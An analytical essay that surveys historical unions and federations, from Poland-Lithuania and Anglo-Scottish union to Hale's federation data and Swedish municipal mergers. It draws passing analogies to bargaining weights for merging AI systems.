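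Poland and Lithuania stayed together for 409 years, but for the first 183 they could not agree on what they had formed. In 1385 Lithuania's pagan grand duke, Jogaila, promised to become a Catholic and to "join" (*applicare*) his country to Poland in return for the Polish crown. Polish politicians took this to mean that Poland had absorbed Lithuania, while the Lithuanians insisted on a brotherhood of equals. Frost (2017), in *Unions, nations and states*, suggests that the vagueness may have been deliberate, since precision can endanger a compromise. The makers of Dai's successor could not leave such a question open, because they would need an exact weight for each side before they could build it.

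A treaty signed at Lublin in 1569 settled the argument by joining Poland and Lithuania in one republic with a common parliament. Lithuania kept its own ministers, army and legal system. But the republic never worked out how its elected kings should govern. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Russia and other neighbours found it easy to pay a deputy to object. By the late eighteenth century the republic was still formally united, but it had lost most of its ability to act and could barely defend itself.

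### Spain and Portugal

In 1578 the young king of Portugal died in battle in Morocco without an heir. Philip II of Spain was one of several people with a strong claim to the throne, and in 1580 he sent 40,000 men to enforce his. The army met only scattered resistance.

Philip then treated Portugal much better than a conquered country. He promised to keep its laws, its separate empire and Portuguese as the language of government, and to appoint no Castilians below the rank of viceroy. These terms appealed to Portugal's nobles, who were also attracted by the silver of Spanish America and by the help Spain could give in defending their trading posts in Asia. The two kingdoms also abolished the customs posts between them, but restored them in 1592.

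The main defect of Portugal's union with Spain was the king's absence. His court was in Madrid, where few Portuguese nobles obtained offices. In 1624 a memorandum advised Philip IV to live in Lisbon for a time and bring Portuguese, Aragonese and Italians into the central government, but he never moved there. Historians usually credit the memorandum to his chief minister, the Count-Duke of Olivares, although *The 1624 "Great Memorial" in 1624, Questions and Textual and Contextual Problems* raises doubts about who wrote it.

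Olivares did press ahead with a plan called the Union of Arms. Spain was fighting the Dutch and had entered the Thirty Years' War in Germany, and Castile could no longer pay most of the cost. He proposed that every territory maintain a fixed number of soldiers to help defend any territory that was attacked. The quotas Abe lists add up to 140,000 men. The table compares these quotas with the tax shares of 1616.

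| | Share of imperial taxes, 1616 | Soldiers under the plan | Share of soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castile (with the Indies in the plan) | 73% | 44,000 | 31% |
| Portugal | 10% | 16,000 | 11% |
| Aragon | 1% | 10,000 | 7% |

The comparison between taxes and soldiers is only approximate, but it helps explain why the plan seemed fair in Madrid and alarming in Aragon. Catalonia and Valencia, which belonged to the same crown as Aragon, were to provide another 22,000 men. Portugal's share hardly differed from what it already paid. But a permanent quota set in Madrid was a larger change than the percentages suggest, because Portugal had joined on the understanding that Madrid would leave its government alone.

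A new tax set off riots in southern Portugal in 1637, and the nobles did little to stop them. In the spring of 1640 Catalonia rebelled against the royal troops stationed there. That November, Olivares told the Portuguese nobility to accompany the king on an expedition against the Catalans. A group of nobles seized the viceroy's palace in Lisbon instead, and in December they made the Duke of Braganza king. Spain fought for 28 years before it recognised Portugal's independence in 1668.

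Catalonia's revolt failed, although Abe thinks the Catalans had worse grievances. They had no royal family of their own, and other monarchies distrusted republics. Their nobles and common people turned on each other. The French came to help but soon governed Catalonia more harshly than Philip had, and in 1652 Barcelona surrendered in exchange for its old rights. Portugal had a credible king, a large empire to offer its friends and, eventually, an alliance with England. The two revolts differed more in people's practical ability to leave, or power of exit, than in how much they wanted to.

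Elliott observes that the union with Spain looked much more beneficial to the Portuguese in 1580 than in 1640. There was no agreed way to revise its terms, so when Olivares wanted different ones, he had to impose them or give up. If he imposed them, the Portuguese could only submit or rebel.

### England and Scotland

James VI of Scotland inherited the English throne in 1603 and became James I of England. Mason finds that from the start Scots saw a union of equals, while the English establishment tended to think that England had acquired Scotland. James wanted to join the two kingdoms' laws, churches and economies, but neither parliament did. According to *Resisting union*, the English Parliament rejected incorporation in 1607 and again in 1670. Free trade between the kingdoms, introduced in 1604, lasted only until 1611.

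In 1608 an English court went further than the politicians by ruling that Scots born after 1603 were English subjects and could hold land in England. The case concerned Robert Calvin, a Scottish toddler who had inherited land there. Frost uses it to show how hard it was to keep two countries completely apart under one king, even when both wanted to stay separate.

Sharing a monarch didn't give England and Scotland a common policy. In 1637 Charles I tried to impose a new prayer book on the Scots, who rebelled. England executed him in 1649 and became a republic, but within days the Scots proclaimed his son king of Great Britain, so the two countries now disagreed about whether to have a king. Oliver Cromwell invaded Scotland and forced it into a single state with England, which lasted until the monarchy returned in 1660.

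In the late 1690s a Scottish company founded a colony at Darien, in what is now Panama, on land that belonged to the king of Spain. William III, who ruled both England and Scotland, needed Spain as an ally against France. His ambassador had to explain to the Spanish court that one of William's kingdoms had invaded Spanish territory against his wishes. William had approved the company as king of Scotland, but he ordered England's colonies not to help it. The colony collapsed, many settlers died, and the investors lost their savings.

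The union nearly ended soon afterwards. Queen Anne had no surviving children, and in 1701 the English Parliament chose the German house of Hanover to succeed her without consulting the Scots. In 1703 and 1704 the Scottish parliament reserved the right to choose a different successor and to make its own decisions on war and peace. England was at war with France, Scotland's old ally, and could not risk a hostile neighbour. In 1705 it threatened to treat Scots as foreigners and ban imports of their cattle and sheep unless they agreed either to negotiate a union or to accept the Hanoverians. According to Our American Revolution's *The Union of England and Scotland*, the trade at risk was more than half of Scotland's total.

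England and Scotland agreed on terms in 1706, and the union took effect in 1707. A parliament of Great Britain, which sat at Westminster, replaced both parliaments. Scots gained free trade with England and its colonies, and accepted the Hanoverian succession. They kept their own law, courts, church and schools.

The bargain over seats resembled the bargain over weights in Dai's formula. Scotland had about a sixth of the combined population, but the treaty set its contribution to the land tax at about 2.4 percent of the total. Scotland received 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, or 8 percent, which was too few for its population but too many for its share of the tax. Neither measure is obviously the right one, and bargaining AI systems would also have to choose what to measure.

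Money also helped, although Scottish politicians had other good reasons to vote for the union. England paid Scotland about £398,000, partly because Scottish taxpayers would now help service England's debts. Much of this compensated people who had lost money at Darien. A separate £20,000 went to some Scottish politicians, officially as unpaid salaries. The poet Robert Burns later wrote that the members who voted for union had been "bought and sold for English gold". That is too simple if the historian Daniel Szechi is right that the union had strong support in Scotland and that London could not easily have forced it through.

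Since 1707 Britain has had one army, one treasury and one foreign policy. Supporters of the exiled Stuart kings rose against the new order in 1715 and 1745, but failed. Scotland regained its own parliament, with limited powers, in 1999. In the independence referendum of September 18, 2014, 55.3 percent of Scottish voters chose to stay in the United Kingdom, on a turnout of almost 85 percent. The British government had agreed in advance to respect the result. Frost notes that many who voted to leave would have preferred a much more powerful Scottish parliament within the United Kingdom.

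The union of England and Scotland has lasted over three centuries and has usually acted as one, although 44.7 percent of voters in Scotland's 2014 referendum wanted to end it. Letting Scotland keep its own institutions probably made the union easier to accept in 1707, since the Scots were giving up less. It also left them with a border, a legal system and a church around which a separate identity could develop. Their power to leave is limited, because the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the Scottish Parliament cannot hold another independence referendum without Westminster's consent.

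### Austria and Hungary

Habsburg kings had ruled Hungary since 1526, but its nobles never accepted that it was a province of Austria. With Russian help, the Habsburgs crushed a Hungarian revolution in 1849 and then governed the country directly from Vienna. In 1866 they lost a war to Prussia and could no longer risk leaving Hungary resentful. The next year Emperor Franz Joseph and Hungary's leaders reached the settlement known as the Compromise.

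The Compromise of 1867 created two states, Austria and Hungary, with separate parliaments and governments. They shared a monarch, foreign policy, the main army and a ministry that financed these common affairs. No common parliament controlled these matters. Instead, each parliament chose a delegation of sixty members every year, and the two delegations sat in separate rooms and exchanged written messages. If they still disagreed after three exchanges, they voted together without debate.

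The settlement's customs union and quota expired every ten years. The quota set each side's share of the common costs that customs revenue didn't cover. Austria at first paid 70 percent and Hungary 30, but by 1907 Hungary's share had risen to 36.4 percent. Hungary had half the delegates throughout, so Austrians complained that its influence far exceeded its share of the costs.

The negotiation due in 1897 over Austria's share of the common costs was the most damaging. Austria's prime minister, Count Badeni, needed Czech votes to get the new terms through parliament, so he ordered officials in Bohemia to use Czech as well as German. German-speaking deputies blocked parliament's business, crowds rioted, and the emperor dismissed Badeni. Parliament never passed the new terms, and governments kept the arrangement going with temporary measures for ten years.

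Austria and Hungary were supposed to share one army permanently, but Hungarian politicians wanted their regiments to take orders in Hungarian. Franz Joseph refused in 1903. When these politicians' parties won the next election, he threatened to give the vote to poorer people and minorities, which would have cost the Hungarian gentry its power. The parties took office in 1906 without winning their demand, and the two states kept one army because of the monarch's threat.

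The union survived every ten-yearly renegotiation, including the one in 1917, so the bargaining is a poor explanation for its end. It broke up in the autumn of 1918, when it was losing a world war and its Czechs, Poles and South Slavs were leaving as well. The renegotiations gave Austria and Hungary a lawful way to change the terms of their union, which Spain and Portugal had lacked, but they also gave every discontented party a set date on which to cause trouble. The partners' interests still diverged during the war, when Hungary held back grain while people in Vienna went hungry.

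The union of Sweden and Norway ended more peacefully. The great powers transferred Norway from Denmark to Sweden's king in 1814. After a short war, the Norwegians accepted him but kept their new constitution. Sweden managed foreign affairs for both countries, which became awkward as Norway's merchant fleet grew and its shipowners wanted their own consuls abroad. In 1905 the king refused to allow separate consuls, and Norway's parliament declared the union over. In a referendum, 368,208 Norwegians voted to confirm this and 184 voted against. Sweden negotiated terms and agreed to the separation.

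### Consent, payment and conquest

Only two of the seven unions became fully incorporating. England and Scotland agreed to theirs by treaty, after England threatened Scottish trade and offered Scotland payments. The union of Castile and Aragon became incorporating through war. In 1700 the Spanish throne passed to a French prince, Philip V, and the Aragonese lands later supported his rival. As Philip defeated them, he abolished their separate institutions, claiming "the rights of a conqueror". Catalonia, where Barcelona held out until 1714, lost its constitution in 1716 but kept most of its private law.

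Poland and Lithuania partly merged in 1569, with only partial consent from the Lithuanians. When Lithuania's leaders walked out of the negotiations, the king transferred several of its southern provinces to Poland, and the leaders came back and signed. But most of Lithuania's lesser nobles wanted a closer union, because they paid for the wars against Moscow and had to fight in them.

None of these unions shows two equal parties freely agreeing to give up their separate institutions. The stronger party could usually threaten the other, but it still needed supporters on the other side. Where it relied on pressure alone, as Cromwell and Olivares did, the attempt failed. Elliott argues that such pressure made people more attached to their separate identity.

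Historians disagree about whether either incorporation had to happen. The economic historian T. C. Smout, whom Abe quotes with approval, found it hard to imagine that Scotland could have stayed out of the union for long. Szabo, in a dissertation on the British and Spanish cases, argues that neither outcome was certain and that people at the time were debating credible alternatives. The English Parliament had turned down a union with Scotland several times before accepting one, which supports Szabo at least on the timing.

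Scotland entered its union by consent and Catalonia by conquest, but both now have large independence movements, which suggests that consent did not produce a more contented union. The two cases differ mainly in what the law allows. Frost points out that Spain's constitution declares the nation indissoluble, whereas Britain's is flexible enough to permit renegotiation. Scotland held an independence vote with London's agreement in 2014, while Spanish police tried to stop a Catalan vote by force in 2017.

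### Were these unions accidents?

Many personal unions began because a royal family ran out of heirs. *Unions and Divisions*, a 2023 book on medieval and Renaissance cases, traces them to genealogical coincidence. Accidents of birth and death could also end them. Britain and Hanover shared monarchs until 1837, and neither country decided to separate. Victoria inherited the British throne, but Hanover's law did not let a woman succeed while a male heir lived. Castile and Aragon might have separated in 1509, when Ferdinand of Aragon had a son by his second wife, but the baby died within hours.

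Unions that began by accident are poor evidence about what parties choose when they are free to merge, but they include badly matched pairs that would never have formed by agreement. Companies tend to avoid the partners they would clash with most, while inheritance gave Portugal and Castile the same king whether or not they suited each other. This somewhat resembles random assignment in an experiment, though royal families chose marriages with inheritance in mind, and Philip II needed an army to enforce his claim to Portugal. Several of the badly matched unions still lasted for generations.

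Not all of these unions were accidents. Treaties established the Kalmar union and the first union of Poland and Lithuania, and even Philip II negotiated the terms on which he would rule Portugal. The agreements of 1569, 1707 and 1867 were also deliberate, and they are the closest of these cases to the merger that Dai imagined. But by the time of these agreements, Poland and Lithuania had been linked for 183 years, England and Scotland for 104, and Austria and Hungary for 341. In each case, the negotiators were deciding what to do about an existing union that war had made hard to keep.

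## How often do federations hold together, and what breaks them?

By political scientists' counts, about three-quarters of modern federations with ethnic divisions have held together. Many of those that broke up were only a few years old. Unlike most kingdoms that share a ruler, federations usually begin with a bargain. But their members keep their own governments, which can later help them leave.

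### Why states federate

The political scientist William Riker gave the best-known answer in his 1964 book *Federalism*. He described a federation as a bargain between politicians. Those who offer it want to control more territory but can't, or would rather not, conquer it. Those who accept give up some independence for the strength of a larger state, because they face a military or diplomatic threat or see a chance to profit from someone else's weakness. Riker thought both motives lay behind every federation since the American one.

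Riker's evidence of a threat was weak in some cases. For Nigeria, which became a federation in 1954, he cited the ambitions of Kwame Nkrumah in what is now Ghana, a much smaller country with two other colonies between it and Nigeria. Riker also considered only federations that had formed. Most states that face a threat make an alliance and stay independent, as NATO's members have, so a threat alone can't explain why a federation forms.

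Joseph Parent's *Uniting States* (2011) offered a stricter version, arguing that states unite voluntarily when a foreign threat is "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". States facing a weak or passing threat need only an alliance, and if one state is in much more danger than the other, the safer one has little reason to give up its independence. Schwartz (2019), in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, objected that Parent had biased his findings by leaving out valid cases, such as the United Arab Republic, the 1958 union of Egypt and Syria. Schwartz found that domestic threats and politicians' personal ambitions can also bring about a union. Syria's leaders feared their own communists, and Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted to lead the Arab world.

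None of these motives requires the members to want the same things in general. States that unite against an invader may still disagree about taxes, religion or slavery.

### The problem of a strong centre

Members that federate for protection have to contribute to it, and each would prefer that the others contribute. They can create a central government to enforce contributions, but then they need protection from that government. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) models both problems in one game.

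Suppose three states can each pay 1 unit a year towards a common navy. Every unit spent creates 2 units of protection, which all three states share equally whether or not they paid. If all three pay, each receives 2 units of protection, a net gain of 1. If only two pay, each state receives 1.33, so the state that didn't pay gains 1.33 and the other two gain only 0.33 each. Whatever the others do, a state does better that year by not paying, so if all three reason this way, none of them pays and there is no navy.

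States that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes avoid this by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. The threat works less well when there are more states, when they care little about the future, or when nobody can see who has paid. So the states set up a central government that collects the money and fines those that don't pay. If it catches half the cheats and fines each of them 3 units, cheating saves a state 1 unit but costs it 1.5 on average, so every state pays.

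The centre now has the money and can keep some for its own officials. Suppose each state values next year's gains at 90 percent of this year's. A loss of 0.4 every year, starting now, is then as bad as a single loss of 4 today. The table shows what a state would do if it lost nothing by leaving, and if it lost 4 units because the centre would send troops.

| Spent on the navy, per unit collected | Protection each state receives | Yearly gain or loss | If leaving is free | If leaving costs 4 |
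|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.8 | Stays | Stays |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | Barely stays | Stays |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | Leaves | Barely stays |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Leaves | Leaves |

The states can't insist on getting back more than 0.9 of each unit, because the centre needs to keep at least 0.1 for carrying on to be worth more to it than taking everything for one year and letting the federation collapse. Many divisions between the limits can last. When states would lose a lot by leaving, the centre can spend as little as 0.3 per unit and the federation will still hold together, even though every member would have been better off outside it from the start.

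The members might try to prevent this by giving the centre less power, but in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the power that makes the centre useful also makes it hard to leave. For example, the army that defends a state against invaders could also be used to occupy it. The centre will also spend least on the members that would find it hardest to leave. A written constitution can help by defining abuses in advance, so that the members can all threaten to leave together.

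The American states' central government was too weak in the 1780s. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money but couldn't tax, and many states didn't pay. Supporters of a stronger government proposed a federal tax several times but failed because a single state could block it. Opponents had a reason beyond self-interest, since the Articles set no clear limits on what Congress could do with a power to tax.

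### What the counts show

In *Divided We Stand* (2004), the political scientist Henry Hale tested whether federations are more likely to break down when one region is so large that its government could rival the central one. A region met his definition if it had a majority of the country's people, or if its share of the population was at least 20 percentage points above the next largest region's. Serbia qualified within Yugoslavia, with 42 percent of the population against Croatia's 20.

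Hale tried to include every federation since the Second World War in which at least one member region was meant for a particular ethnic group. He began with two international surveys, added later cases and consulted regional experts. He left out island microstates, countries where only some regions had their own governments, and federations without meaningful regional elections. He counted a state as collapsed if, for at least a year, it lost more than half of its minority regions or a civil war suspended normal government across the whole country.

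| | Collapsed | Held together but ended ethnic federalism | Still a federation in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a dominant ethnic region | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Without one | 0 | 2 | 11 |

Half of the 14 federations with a dominant region collapsed, and none of the 13 others did. If dominant regions made no difference, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 260 tries. Federations that abolished their federal arrangement without breaking up also matter for de Figueiredo and Weingast's argument. Pakistan, Cameroon and Indonesia did this, though Pakistan had earlier lost Bangladesh. Only 15 of the 27 were still federations when Hale wrote.

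Hale gives three reasons why one big region is dangerous. Its leaders can claim to speak for more of the people than the central government does. Smaller regions stop believing the central government's promises to them, since it can't risk offending the big one. And people in the big region can easily imagine it as a country of its own, because it already has borders and a parliament.

At independence, Nigeria's Northern region held about 55 percent of the population. Fear of northern rule contributed to a coup, the secession of Biafra in the south-east and a civil war from 1967 to 1970. The military government split the regions into smaller states, and by 2004 there were 37 federal units. Nigeria has had coups and much violence since then, but no other secession like Biafra's. Hale's theory suggests that a federation is safer when its largest group is internally divided.

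Hale's evidence is good, but the figure of one in 260 overstates its strength because the cases are not independent. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up as communism collapsed. Nigeria appears more than once among the survivors, although coups ended two of its republics. Hale's dates also matter, because he considered the Soviet Union a true federation only from its regional elections of 1990, and so counted a union of 69 years as a federation that lasted less than two.

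Later events give the theory mixed support. Hale noted that no federation with a dominant region had lasted close to twenty years, but four of the survivors dated only from the 1990s. Serbia and Montenegro separated in 2006. Belgium, Bosnia and Tanzania have now lasted more than thirty years, though Bosnia has had foreign peacekeepers throughout. Ethiopia, which has no dominant region by Hale's definition, fought a terrible war in its Tigray region from 2020 to 2022. Ethiopia would probably still count as a survivor, because normal government continued elsewhere in the country.

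The political scientist Liam Anderson later assembled a larger set of cases, summarised in The Global Observatory's *For Ukraine and Iraq, the Case for Ethnofederalism* (2014). He counted 41 countries since 1945 that had given territory and self-government to ethnic groups, including undemocratic countries and those that did so for just one region. Ten had failed. His figures support Hale's argument about the largest group. Eight countries had divided their dominant group among several regions, as Canada and India do, and none failed. Of the 12 countries where every major group had a single homeland, 8 failed. The remaining 21 were centralised states with one or more self-governing regions, and 2 failed, when South Sudan left Sudan and when Russia took Crimea from Ukraine.

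Anderson also reported that none of the failed federations was a genuine democracy, with Serbia and Montenegro as a partial exception. Czechoslovakia seems to contradict this, since it had held two free elections before it divided at the end of 1992. Even where the pattern holds, democracy may not be the reason federations survive, because governments often suspend elections when a country is already breaking up.

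Both sets contain countries that were in trouble to begin with. In Anderson's, 31 of the 41 adopted regional self-government after a centralised state had failed, often after a war. *Ethnofederalism and the Management of Ethnic Conflict* (Anderson 2016) argues that where these arrangements failed, no other institutions could plausibly have succeeded. If that is right, a failure rate of one in four is quite low for countries in such difficulty. But this evidence is of little use for judging federations such as Australia, which both researchers left out because its states don't represent ethnic groups.

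### Federations that failed early

By contrast, *Why Federations Fail* (1968), by the international law specialist Thomas Franck, covers only failures: the West Indies, Central Africa, Singapore's membership of Malaysia, and a planned East African federation that never formed. The table leaves out the East African federation and adds three other short-lived unions, two from around 1960 and one from the 1980s.

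| Union | How long it lasted | The dispute that ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Mali Federation (Senegal and present-day Mali) | 2 months, 1960 | How to divide power, and who would gain economically |
| Singapore in Malaysia | 23 months, 1963–65 | The political position of the Malays, and taxes |
| Egypt and Syria | 3 years 7 months, 1958–61 | Egyptian control of Syria |
| West Indies | 4 years 5 months, 1958–62 | Taxes and the powers of the centre |
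| Senegambia (Senegal and the Gambia) | 7 years, 1982–89 | The Gambia's fear of absorption |
| Central Africa | 10 years, 1953–63 | Rule by the white minority |

The West Indies Federation joined ten British island territories. Jamaica had about half the people but only 17 of the 45 elected seats in the federal parliament. The federal government could not collect income tax for its first five years and had a smaller budget than Jamaica's. Trinidad's leaders wanted a stronger centre. Many Jamaicans feared that it would tax their new industries to support the smaller islands, and in September 1961, 54 percent of Jamaican voters chose to leave. Trinidad's premier, Eric Williams, said that one from ten leaves nought, and took Trinidad out rather than support the remaining islands. The federation had a weak centre, as in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, and it broke up largely over whether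 to make it stronger. Leaving was easy for Jamaica because Britain had agreed that it could become independent alone.

In Central Africa, Britain combined Southern Rhodesia, Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland (now Zimbabwe, Zambia and Malawi) into a federation. White settlers, who were less than 5% of the population, controlled the federal government. Taxes on Northern Rhodesia's copper paid for development that favoured Southern Rhodesia. African leaders had opposed the federation from the start. After unrest in Nyasaland in 1959, Britain gradually gave Africans there and in Northern Rhodesia control of their own governments, and both soon left the federation. Most of the people in the federation had never accepted a compromise, so its breakup doesn't show that a compromise failed.

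Singapore entered Malaysia in September 1963 with about a sixth of the population but only 15 of the 159 seats in parliament. Malay leaders had wanted to limit Singapore's seats because most Singaporeans were Chinese, and they feared losing their political majority. In return, Singapore kept control of its education and labour policy. Singapore's governing party still contested elections on the mainland in 1964 and campaigned for equal treatment of all races. The two governments also quarrelled over Singapore's share of taxes and a promised common market. Riots between Malays and Chinese killed dozens of people in 1964.

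Singapore separated from Malaysia in August 1965. Papers kept by Singapore's finance minister, Goh Keng Swee, show that he had secretly negotiated the separation with Malaysian leaders, although it was long described as an expulsion. Both sides apparently preferred separation to more riots. Hale counts the case as a success for Malaysia because the rest of the country held together, while Franck counts it as a failed federation. Both classifications are reasonable, but Franck's better fits the question of whether Singapore and Malaya could become one lasting actor.

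Singapore's exit also fits poorly with Riker's account. Indonesia was fighting an undeclared war against Malaysia at the time and had set off bombs in Singapore. A shared enemy helped bring the members together but wasn't enough to stop the separation.

Franck concluded that these federations failed because the leaders and people of each part didn't want a federation for its own sake. They wanted independence, markets or protection, and lost interest once they could get these another way. This sounds right for Jamaica, but it's weaker as a general explanation. Franck's book is about failures, so it can't show that the founders of successful federations were any more committed at the start. Popular support also isn't always enough to save a federation. Czechoslovakia's leaders quarrelled over economic policy and dissolved the federation even though, according to Hale, majorities of both Czechs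 and Slovaks wanted to keep it.

### The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia

The Soviet Union gave each of its fifteen republics a parliament, ministries, a flag and a constitutional right to leave. For decades these mattered little, because the Communist Party made the decisions in every republic. In 1990 the republics held competitive elections, which made their parliaments answerable to voters.

The Russian republic, with just over half of the Soviet population, did the most damage. Its parliament declared in June 1990 that its laws took priority over Soviet ones. It then broke up the Soviet state bank by offering local managers ownership of their branches if they registered with a new Russian central bank. When hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, Boris Yeltsin, the republic's leader, had an elected government behind him, and he defeated them. Hale points out that Russia's provincial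 governors complained about Yeltsin's government in the 1990s much as Yeltsin had complained about the Soviet one. But ethnic Russians outside the minority regions were divided among 57 provinces, so no single governor could do what Yeltsin had done.

Public opinion also changed quickly once voters had an alternative to the union. In March 1991 about 70 percent of voters in Ukraine supported keeping a reformed union. On December 1, more than 90 percent voted for independence. Later that month Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

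Yugoslavia's six republics had their own governments, and also local defence forces that the communists had created to resist an invasion. The federal presidency rotated among the republics and provinces, but in May 1991 Serbia and its allies refused to let Croatia's representative take his turn. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June. Slovenia's local force held off the federal army for ten days, until the army withdrew. Croatia and Bosnia, which had large Serb populations, suffered years of war.

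### Settled by war: the United States and Switzerland

The American states replaced the Articles of Confederation in 1789 with a constitution that let the federal government tax and listed its powers. They did so by agreement, but Bunk's *A Shotgun Wedding*, a review of Eli Merritt's history of the Revolution, describes jealousy and barely disguised hostility between the regions. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it joined by 34 votes to 32 after the federal Senate had voted to cut off its trade.

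The constitution left the states free to keep slavery, and the North and South each feared that the other would gain control of the federal government. Politicians managed this fear mainly by keeping the two sides balanced. When Missouri asked to join as a slave state, Congress admitted Maine as a free one in 1820. In 1832 South Carolina declared that it would not apply federal import duties. De Figueiredo and Weingast interpret this as an attempt to make leaving easier, since a state that can ignore any federal law it dislikes is almost independent. President Andrew Jackson threatened to use force, and Congress lowered the duties. Jackson's party then dominated politics for a generation by promising that the federal government would do very little, which suited slaveholders.

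The arrangement failed in the 1850s. After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery from spreading, eleven southern states left the Union. Like the Soviet republics, these states already had legislatures, governors and soldiers. The war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers and ended in the South's complete defeat.

Three constitutional amendments then abolished slavery, made former slaves citizens and forbade states to deny men the vote because of their race. Congress refused to readmit most southern states until they ratified the citizenship amendment. In 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that a state cannot secede unilaterally. But after federal troops stopped protecting the last Reconstruction governments in 1877, white southerners regained control and, over the next few decades, took the vote from most black citizens. White people in the North and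 South came to accept the same union partly because the North stopped insisting on rights for black people in the South. No state has tried to leave since, but the federal government had to enforce those rights again in the 1950s and 1960s.

Switzerland's war was much smaller. In the 1840s its cantons were joined only by a loose treaty. Liberal, mostly Protestant cantons wanted a stronger central government and fewer privileges for the Catholic Church. Seven Catholic cantons formed a defensive league, the Sonderbund, and in November 1847 the majority of cantons sent an army to dissolve it. The fighting lasted less than four weeks and killed about a hundred people.

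The winners wrote a federal constitution the next year. Most of the defeated cantons voted against it but had to accept it. The constitution banned the Jesuits, a Catholic order whose presence had helped start the quarrel, and the ban lasted until 1973. But it gave every full canton two seats in the upper house whatever its size, and left churches and schools largely to the cantons, so the losers could live much as before. A Catholic conservative first joined the seven-member federal government in 1891.

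In both Switzerland and the United States, people who had agreed to a union later disagreed about whether they could leave it, and they settled the question by war. Agreement mattered again afterwards, when Swiss Catholics and white southerners regained a share of power, which gave them a reason to stay. The Swiss reconciled with far less harm, perhaps because their war was too short to leave much hatred behind.

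### Alberta and southern Yemen in 2026

Canada has since tried to set legal rules for leaving. In 1995, 49.4 percent of voters in Quebec supported a proposal for sovereignty. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a province could not leave unilaterally, but that if a clear majority voted to leave in response to a clear question, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate.

Alberta, an oil-producing province whose leaders have long complained about federal energy policy, held its own vote on October 19, 2026, on whether to stay in Canada or begin the legal process for a binding referendum on separation. With about three-quarters of polling stations reporting, 75.9 percent had voted to stay (Cournoyer, *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*, 2026). Premier Danielle Smith promised not to call another referendum on separation while she is in office (BNN Bloomberg, *‘I will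 honour this mandate’*, 2026), but separatists said they were just getting started.

The same ballot had nine other questions, mostly about immigration and changes to the constitution. At that stage of the count, eight looked likely to pass, including some that would give the province more power. Many Albertans seem to want to stay in Canada on different terms. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, a member that can leave easily gets a better deal, so a province may benefit from having a separatist movement that loses. The vote is unusually direct evidence on whether a federation can last without force, because Albertans could begin to leave by voting and most of them chose not to.

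North and South Yemen united in May 1990 as a single state, not a federation, but they bargained over shares of power much as federations do. The South had about a fifth of the people and received 111 of the 301 seats in parliament and two of the five places on the presidential council. The agreed split of seats lasted until the 1993 election, in which the South's ruling party came third with 56. The two armies had never merged, and in 1994 they fought each other. The North won within about two months.

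The North's victory kept Yemen together but did not settle the dispute. The government forced thousands of southern soldiers out of their jobs, and in 2007 some of them began protests that grew into a new separatist movement. During Yemen's later civil war, the movement gained weapons and a foreign sponsor, the United Arab Emirates. In December 2025 the Southern Transitional Council, the main separatist body, seized the oil-rich province of Hadhramaut from forces backed by Saudi Arabia. The council soon controlled the territory of the former South Yemen (Dahlgren 2026, *Yemen After the Saudi-Emirati Split*), and crowds called on its leader, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, to declare independence.

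The separatists lost most of their gains within weeks to a Saudi-backed counteroffensive. On January 7, 2026, al-Zubaidi lost his seat on Yemen's ruling council. Two days later a delegation in Riyadh announced that the separatist council had dissolved, but other leaders rejected the announcement, according to The Levant Files' *Yemen's Separatists Enter the Regional War* (2026). The movement later relaunched under a new name. By August, Knox was reporting in *A brewing conflict within anti-Houthi coalition risks another Yemen war* (2026) that tension between the separatists and the government could lead to open war.

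In October southern troops were fighting on the government's side against the Houthis, the armed movement that holds the capital and most of the old North. Al-Zubaidi said the reward for the southern soldiers' deaths had to be an independent South Yemen.

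## What do mergers of towns show about loyalty to the old unit?

Mergers of towns allow better comparisons than the other unions because a single reform can merge many towns and leave others unchanged. Sweden cut the number of its municipalities from 2,498 to 1,037 in 1952, and Denmark cut its number from 271 to 98 in 2007. Governments imposed both reforms, so the towns' wishes had less influence on which of them merged.

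No reform gives a perfect comparison. Denmark made almost every municipality with fewer than 20,000 people merge, so hardly any small unmerged ones remained for comparison. Finland let councils decide for themselves, which left plenty of small unmerged municipalities, but these may have differed from the ones that merged. Researchers address these problems mainly by following merged and unmerged municipalities over time. If the two groups' debts rise at the same rate for years and then diverge once a merger is expected, the merger is a likely cause.

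### Borrowing before the merger

Suppose a town of 1,000 people is about to merge with a town of 9,000, and everyone will pay the same tax afterwards. The small town borrows 1 million to build a swimming pool that is worth only 300,000 to its residents. They will repay a tenth of the loan, or 100,000, so they gain 200,000. The larger town's residents will repay 900,000 for a pool they may never use, and the two towns together lose 700,000. The larger town has much less reason to borrow before the merger, since its residents would repay nine-tenths of the debt themselves.

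Economists call this a common pool problem, and it resembles a federation in which each member hopes the others will pay for the navy. It lasts only from the decision to merge until the merger itself, while each council still controls its own spending but expects the other towns to share its bills. If councils think only of their present residents, they should borrow more during this period, and the smallest partners should borrow the most. The second prediction is a version of the "law of 1/n", so called because each of n equal towns pays only 1/n of the cost of its own projects.

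Jordahl and Liang's *Merged municipalities, higher debt* (2010) tested both predictions on Sweden's 1952 reform. Parliament approved the plan in 1946, so councils had more than five years' notice, and the law made each new municipality responsible for the debts of the old ones. The reform left 304 rural municipalities unchanged. The paper found that the prospect of a merger accounted for 52 percent of the merging municipalities' new debt, or 1.5 percent of their revenues. But municipalities did not borrow more when they had more people to share the debt with.

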